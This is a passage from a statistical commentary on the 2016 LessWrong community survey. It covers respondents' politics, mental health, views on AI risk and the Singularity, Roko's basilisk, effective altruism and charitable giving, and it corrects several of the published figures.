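The best available breakdown of respondents' politics comes from a table ingres made to compare donations across political groups. It covers 1,515 people, apparently everyone who chose a detailed affiliation.

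| Affiliation | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left-libertarian | 245 | 16.2% |
| Social democrat | 237 | 15.6% |
| Progressive | 217 | 14.3% |
| Libertarian | 190 | 12.5% |
| Other | 132 | 8.7% |
| Pragmatist | 131 | 8.6% |
| Socialist | 126 | 8.3% |
| Moderate | 67 | 4.4% |
| Anarchist | 50 | 3.3% |
| Conservative | 38 | 2.5% |
| Futarchist | 31 | 2.0% |
| Neoreactionary | 28 | 1.8% |
| Communist | 13 | 0.9% |
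| Objectivist | 10 | 0.7% |

Futarchists, who support Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets decide which policies a government adopts, outnumbered communists by more than two to one. Conservatives were rare. Among Americans there were five registered Democrats for every registered Republican, compared with four in 2014, though nearly half of the Americans were not registered with any party. Turnout was high, with 68.9% of respondents having voted in their country's last major national election. That probably understates turnout among eligible voters, since the question had no option for people who were ineligible.

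Neoreactionaries have attracted the most attention from outsiders. Their movement is hostile to democracy and equality, and some of its supporters took part in discussions on LessWrong, although Yudkowsky rejected neoreaction. At least one later account of LessWrong cites the survey, by way of a 2020 book on the alt-right by Patrik Hermansson and three co-authors, as evidence that the movement had few adherents there. It gives a figure of 28 out of 3,060 respondents, or 0.92%.

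The count of 28 neoreactionaries is right, but 0.92% is a misleading share. Its denominator matches the incomplete first results file and includes people who never answered the question about politics. Among those who did, the share was 1.8%. That is almost unchanged from 2014, when there were 29 neoreactionaries, or 1.9% of respondents. Comparing the 2014 figure with 0.92% would wrongly suggest that the share had halved.

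Either way, neoreactionaries were a very small part of the sample. This only partly answers the critics, because a head count doesn't measure how much these people wrote or who read it, and a small group can be prominent on a forum where most people never comment. The count also leaves out people who sympathized with neoreaction but preferred another label.

Which political label people choose also depends heavily on how a survey presents the options. For his blog's 2022 survey, Alexander changed the example for "neoreactionary" from Singapore to the writings of Curtis Yarvin, a leading figure in the movement. The number who chose it dropped by more than half, which he attributed to the wording. On LessWrong's 2014 survey, he had renamed "Socialist" as "Social Democratic" but kept the same description, and about eight percentage points' worth of liberals switched to it.

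### Mental health

ingres asked respondents about a series of mental health conditions, and whether a professional had diagnosed them or they had diagnosed themselves. ingres then compared the rates of formal diagnosis with rates for the general population, taken from Wikipedia. Respondents had markedly higher rates of three conditions: autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and depression. ingres thought the rates of depression "so extraordinarily high" that the next survey should ask more about it, including whether people were depressed at the time.

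Autism and depression were already common among respondents in 2014, when 6.5% reported a formal diagnosis of autism and another 11.2% had diagnosed themselves. For depression the figures were 18.2% and 25.5%. At least 26% of respondents had some formal diagnosis, but only 36% answered "no" to every condition, so the proportion with a mental illness could have been anywhere from 26% to 64%, depending on how far you trust self-diagnosis and what you assume about blank answers.

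Comparisons with Wikipedia's base rates are weak evidence about how unusual these people were. ingres preferred American rates when available, though nearly half of the respondents lived elsewhere. Base rates can also cover different periods, such as a lifetime or a single year. If 15% of people have depression at some point in their lives and 5% have it in a given year, the 18.2% from 2014 would be 1.2 times the first rate and 3.6 times the second.

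The sample was 83.5% male, and doctors diagnose autism and ADHD more often in males, so it should have higher rates of both than the general population even if its members are otherwise typical. Depression is more common among women, so adjusting for sex would make the sample's excess of depression look larger. People with a diagnosis may also have been more likely to answer questions about it. A fairer comparison would use people of the same age, sex and country who had answered the same questions.

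Joke answers distort the figures for rare conditions more than those for common ones. ingres passed on an observation that three people who had ticked FortForecast, the decoy community, "had the entire DSM split up between them" (the DSM is the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses). Three false answers would hardly affect the figure for depression. But in 2014 only seven people reported a formal diagnosis of schizophrenia and five reported one of borderline personality disorder, so three more of either would have raised its rate substantially.

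On accessibility, ingres thought that LessWrong probably suited autistic people well enough already, and that no simple policy would help with depression. ingres suggested that writers could help readers with ADHD by using more headings and better charts, and by rewarding the reader more often. ingres also recommended a talk on ADHD, over four hours long, by the psychologist Russell Barkley.

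## What respondents said about AI risk, the future and effective altruism

More respondents picked an engineered pandemic or nuclear war as the greatest threat to humanity than picked artificial intelligence. The survey asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, and 1,577 people answered:

| Disaster | Respondents | Share | Published change since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
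| Engineered pandemic | 355 | 22.5% | +1.9 |
| Nuclear war | 326 | 20.6% | +4.8 |
| Unfriendly AI | 271 | 17.2% | +1.0 |
| Environmental collapse | 252 | 16.0% | +1.5 |
| Economic or political collapse | 136 | 8.6% | −1.4 |
| Natural pandemic | 120 | 7.6% | +0.1 |
| Asteroid strike | 64 | 4.1% | −0.2 |
| Other | 35 | 2.2% | |
| Nanotechnology | 18 | 1.1% | −2.0 |

"Unfriendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for a powerful machine intelligence whose goals are incompatible with human welfare.

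ingres wondered whether the rise in nuclear war came from new respondents or from world events. The published changes are probably a little too high, because the 2014 percentages include blanks. The eight named disasters account for 97.8% of answers in 2016 but only about 92.1% in 2014. If everyone else in 2014 had left the question blank, excluding them would raise that year's share for nuclear war to 17.2% and for unfriendly AI to 17.6%. Nuclear war gained at least 3.4 points either way, but unfriendly AI may not have gained at all.

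The 17.2% is the share of respondents who considered AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. It doesn't measure how likely they thought such a catastrophe was, or how many of them were worried about AI. Someone who gave AI a 1% chance would choose it if every other risk seemed less likely, while someone who gave AI 9% and an engineered pandemic 10% would choose the pandemic. The answers also depend on the categories, since at least 30% would have chosen pandemics if the survey had combined the two kinds.

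In a separate question, respondents estimated the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without any such disaster. The median among 1,455 answers was 80% and the mean was 76.3%, so the typical respondent put the total risk at about 20%. These answers still don't show how much risk respondents attributed to AI. For example, if two people both put the total at 20% and treat the nine options as mutually exclusive, the one who chooses AI could give it anything from just over 2% to the full 20%. The other could choose an engineered pandemic and still give AI nearly 10%, and so be more worried about AI than the first.

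Respondents were also lukewarm about AI as a topic. When asked about a successor to LessWrong, 31.1% wanted less focus on AI, 12.6% wanted more and 56.3% wanted no change. This doesn't necessarily mean they thought the risk was small, since someone could think AI is the greatest danger of the century and still want a forum about human reasoning to discuss something else. The complaint persisted in the 2024 survey, where AI overload appeared in a summary of what people disliked about LessWrong that Screwtape generated with a language model.

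### The Singularity

Respondents estimated the year by which the Singularity had a 50% chance of happening, assuming it happened at all. The median answer was 2080 and the most common was 2100. The mean was about 8 × 10^16 because ingres didn't filter out implausible answers.

One person's answer accounts for nearly all of that. Dividing the published sum by the mean gives 1,233 answers. If one was 10^20 and the rest were tiny by comparison, the mean should be 10^20/1,233, or 8.11 × 10^16, and the standard deviation should be 10^20/√1,233, or 2.85 × 10^18. Both match the published figures. The mean would still be unusable without that answer, since the remaining 1,232 add up to about 5.9 billion and average roughly the year 4.8 million. The median is usable because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are.

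The median year given for the Singularity leaves out the strongest doubters, because the survey told them to leave the box blank. At least 344 people named a disaster but no year for the Singularity. If all of them were doubters, counting their blanks as "never" would move the median to the 64th percentile of the years given, which is probably later than 2080.

The most recent survey with results on LessWrong's list is Screwtape's from 2024. Its median estimate for the year of the Singularity was 2040, and half of the 201 answers fell between 2032 and 2060. The typical respondent placed the Singularity 16 years away in 2024, compared with 64 years away in 2016.

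Some of that change could come from who took part. In 2024, 15.4% of respondents worked or studied in AI, up from 3.5% in 2016, and the 2024 sample was much smaller. But respondents in 2024 weren't more willing to believe strange things in general. The mean probability that the universe is a simulation hardly changed (25.3% in 2016 and 25.8% in 2024), and neither did the mean probability of reviving someone frozen today. The mean probability that someone alive today will live to 1,000 rose from 25.3% to 37.1%, as you'd expect if respondents thought very advanced technology had come closer.

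Screwtape also reported a median of 30% for "Global catastrophic risk, fixed". If this is the probability of a disaster, as the label suggests, it is 10 percentage points higher than the 20% implied by the 2016 answers. The word "fixed" suggests that the question was reworded, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

### Automation and genetic engineering

Economists call the belief that machines cause lasting unemployment the Luddite fallacy, and 69.1% of those who answered in 2016 said that it wasn't a fallacy. ingres took this as a measure of worry about automation, but the question is awkward because someone who thinks that machines have always created enough new jobs, but won't in future, could defend either answer.

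Respondents also predicted when most people in their country would have trouble finding work because of automation. Among the 1,048 people who gave a year, the median was 2050, thirty years before the median for the Singularity. This comparison is loose because some people answered only one of the two questions.

Of 1,523 people, 81.3% thought the end of work would be a good thing. They still had worries about it, and the survey made them pick two:

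- the rich taking everything (1,066)
- despair at having no work (543)
- people idling destructively (513)
- machines having no need of humans and leaving them to starve or killing them (416)

ingres published the first as 34.7%, but that is out of all records. If everybody who answered had ticked two of these four, there would have been 1,269 people, and 84% of them would have chosen the rich. If as many people answered as had answered the previous question, the figure would be 70%. Either way it was a large majority, not a third.

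Respondents were even more positive about genetic engineering. Of those who answered, 95.9% would consider having their child genetically modified for some reason. 85.5% said yes to preventing an inheritable disease, 67.8% to improvements such as higher intelligence, and 31.0% to cosmetic changes. Sixty-six people had ruled out modification for any reason, but only 28 ruled it out when the next question mentioned disease, so some of the opposition evidently came from people who hadn't thought of disease.

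### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is named after the LessWrong user who proposed it. In the argument, as the RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* explains, a future superintelligence wants to prevent existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The sooner it exists, the more it can prevent. If people today foresee that it will punish anyone who didn't help create it, they have a reason to help, so it has a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes those who didn't. But punishing people later can't change what they did earlier, so the argument needs a decision theory under which carrying out the threat is still rational, and a superintelligence that would reason this way.

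ingres gave the basilisk a whole section because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation. Of 2,077 people, 73.2% knew what it was. Nearly as many had read the argument on RationalWiki (314) as in Roko's original post (323).

Of those who answered, 75 people (5.1%) said the argument was correct, 23.1% said it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 71.8% said it was wrong. ingres had expected a couple of per cent at most to call it correct, and noted that 5% was just above the "lizardman constant", Alexander's name for the few per cent of people who will agree to anything in a survey, such as that lizardmen run the world. ingres regretted not including a control question asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus.

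Without the control, it's hard to know how many of the 75 were joking. Eight of them had said elsewhere that they didn't know what the basilisk was. Only one claimed to have read all of Synthesis, the invented story, so they weren't mostly people who said yes to everything. Screwtape did include a control in 2024, which asked for the probability that the Earth is flat, and only four of 246 people put it above 1%. The rate of joke answers among LessWrong's readers may therefore be lower than the usual constant, though a yes-or-no question about a notorious in-joke probably attracts more joke answers.

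ingres also found it interesting that 4.2% of people thought such thought experiments dangerous purely for reasons of decision theory, close to the 5.1% who called the basilisk correct. But these were mostly different people. Only about 20 of the 63 who gave that answer were among the 75 believers. Another 16 or so believers thought there were both decision-theoretic and social dangers. That leaves about 36 people, or 2.5%, who called the argument correct and also thought it dangerous in the way it is supposed to be.

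Few people had worried about it for long. ingres reported that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure includes 714 people who had never worried. Of the 804 who had, 711 (88%) worried for an hour or less and 93 for a day or longer, including 13 who worried for a month or longer.

Even the 804 is probably too many. Only 331 people said they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, including 189 who said they worried about everything. Hundreds of people must have reported a few seconds or minutes of worry that they didn't regard as anxiety. People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk.

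### Did the basilisk bring in money?

Some critics had suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, profited from belief in the basilisk. ingres checked and found that people who believed in the basilisk and people who had ever worried about it were each about twice as likely as other respondents to have donated to MIRI.

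The result for believers depends on very few people. MIRI had 100 donors in the survey, roughly 6% of the respondents who got that far. At that rate, 75 people would include four or five donors, so doubling the rate adds about five. The believers gave about 5% of the money, no more than their share of respondents.

ingres thought that people who could worry about the basilisk were likely to worry about AI in general, and gave to MIRI for that reason. ingres also thought the survey couldn't test this, because fear of the basilisk is itself a kind of fear about AI. But a partial test is possible. An analyst could take only the 271 people who chose unfriendly AI as the likeliest disaster, and see whether those who had worried about the basilisk still gave more often. If they didn't, general concern about AI would be the better explanation. If they did, it still wouldn't prove that the basilisk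 had made them donate, since MIRI's supporters have more reason than most to read about it in the first place.

### Effective altruism

Far more people had a connection to effective altruism than to MIRI. Of those who answered, 89.3% knew what effective altruism was and 79% had a positive or mostly positive opinion of it. Although 39.2% (665 people) identified as effective altruists, only 18.4% (314) took part in the community. In addition, 39.3% said effective altruism had caused them to make donations they otherwise wouldn't have made. That figure relies on their own guesses about what they would have done, and people who like a movement may give it too much credit.

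ingres put the rise in identification since 2014 at 11 points, while warning that the 2014 percentages didn't add up to 100. The figures imply that 28.1% of all respondents identified as effective altruists in 2014, against 39.2% of those who answered in 2016. As a share of all records, the 2016 figure would be 21.6%, and the rise would become a fall. With so many blanks in 2016, neither comparison is fair.

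The 2016 question also offered only yes and no as answers. Screwtape's 2024 survey asked whether people considered themselves members of the movement and let them answer "sorta". In that survey, 26.0% said yes and 30.6% said sorta.

ingres published the numbers for each community, a selection of which follows:

| Community | Effective altruists | Active members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Hub | 86 | 99 | 86.9% |
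| Good Judgement Open (forecasting) | 23 | 31 | 74.2% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 89 | 151 | 58.9% |
| LessWrong meetups | 109 | 216 | 50.5% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 175 | 352 | 49.7% |
| r/rational | 117 | 275 | 42.5% |
| Slate Star Codex | 343 | 837 | 41.0% |
| LessWrong | 136 | 354 | 38.4% |
| Hacker News | 91 | 253 | 36.0% |
| LessWrong's main chat channel | 19 | 77 | 24.7% |

These shares are too low, because ingres divided by all active members and so counted anyone who had skipped the question as a "no". LessWrong's 38.4% isn't directly comparable with the overall 39.2%, which leaves out blanks. Dividing the 665 effective altruists by the 1,950 people who answered the question about communities gives a better benchmark of 34%. By that standard, LessWrong's members were slightly more likely than average to be effective altruists, and people who went to meetups were more likely still.

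### Where the money went

Respondents reported giving about $2.39 million to charity over the past year. The number of donors to each cause comes from dividing the published sum by the mean:

| Recipient | Total | Donors | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $483,935 | 254 | $1,905 | $300 |
| GiveDirectly | $154,410 | 108 | $1,430 | $450 |
| MIRI | $141,793 | 100 | $1,418 | $100 |
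| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $127,101 | 40 | $3,178 | $150 |
| Animal rights charities | $83,130 | 76 | $1,094 | $154 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | $47,908 | 57 | $840 | $200 |
| Political campaigns | $38,444 | 105 | $366 | $50 |
| Wikipedia | $12,766 | 240 | $53 | $20 |
| Charities against nuclear risk | $491 | 6 | $82 | $75 |

The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, received more than three times as much as MIRI. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, and CFAR runs workshops on reasoning. In response to a separate question, 85 people said they had given another $169,301 to charities other than MIRI and CFAR that work on existential risk. Nuclear war was the second most common choice of disaster, picked by 326 people, but only six had given to charities working on it.

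The means are far above the medians because a few people gave very large amounts. CFAR's figures are the most extreme, with one person giving between 43% and 66% of its $127,101 total. This range follows from the standard deviation of its 40 gifts, which was $12,969. With *n* donors, the sum of the squared gifts is (*n* − 1) times the squared standard deviation, plus *n* times the squared mean, which is about 6.96 billion for CFAR. That sum can't be more than the largest gift multiplied by the total, so the largest gift was at least about $55,000. It was at most the square root of the sum, or about $83,000.

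By the same calculation, the largest gift to MIRI was at least $22,000. The median gift was $100, so the smaller half of its donors gave at most $5,000 in total. A ranking of causes by total money mostly reflects the choices of a few rich or unusually generous people, and one false answer could change it. ingres also warned that somebody could claim to have given $50,000 and nobody would be able to tell.

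### Moral anxiety

Effective altruists were arguing at the time about whether their appeals made people feel guilty, and whether guilt worked. In the survey, 29.6% had felt moral anxiety over effective altruism, and another 10.9% had but said they worried about everything. ingres left out that second group and compared average donations:

| | Anxious | Not anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | $1,842 (249 people) | $1,838 (314 people) |
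| Everyone else | $258 (244 people) | $480 (679 people) |
| Both groups combined | $1,058 (493 people) | $909 (993 people) |

ingres published the first two rows and thought it "fairly conclusive" that anxiety is not a good way to get people to give more. The third row, calculated from the other two, points the other way. Anxious people gave more on average because about half of them were effective altruists, compared with about a third of the others.

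Which row matters depends on whether anxiety leads people to become effective altruists. If it does, and they then give more, comparing people within each group hides that effect. ingres considered this possibility and answered "Maybe." But the combined row doesn't show that anxiety increases giving. People who read a lot about effective altruism may be more likely both to join and to feel anxious, even if the anxiety didn't cause them to join or give.

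One large gift could also change the averages substantially. An extra $54,000 from one anxious person outside the movement would have closed the gap between $258 and $480, and according to CFAR's figures, at least one respondent gave about that much or more. Multiplying each average by its number of people accounts for only $1.42 million of the $2.39 million in reported donations. Either people outside the comparison gave the other 40%, or ingres used a different measure of giving. Either way, a few missing gifts could change the result.

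Anxiety might affect participation as well as donations. In the movement's own survey, which began in November 2015, 37% of the effective altruists who answered said that insecurity about not being "EA enough" sometimes stopped them from acting or participating more.
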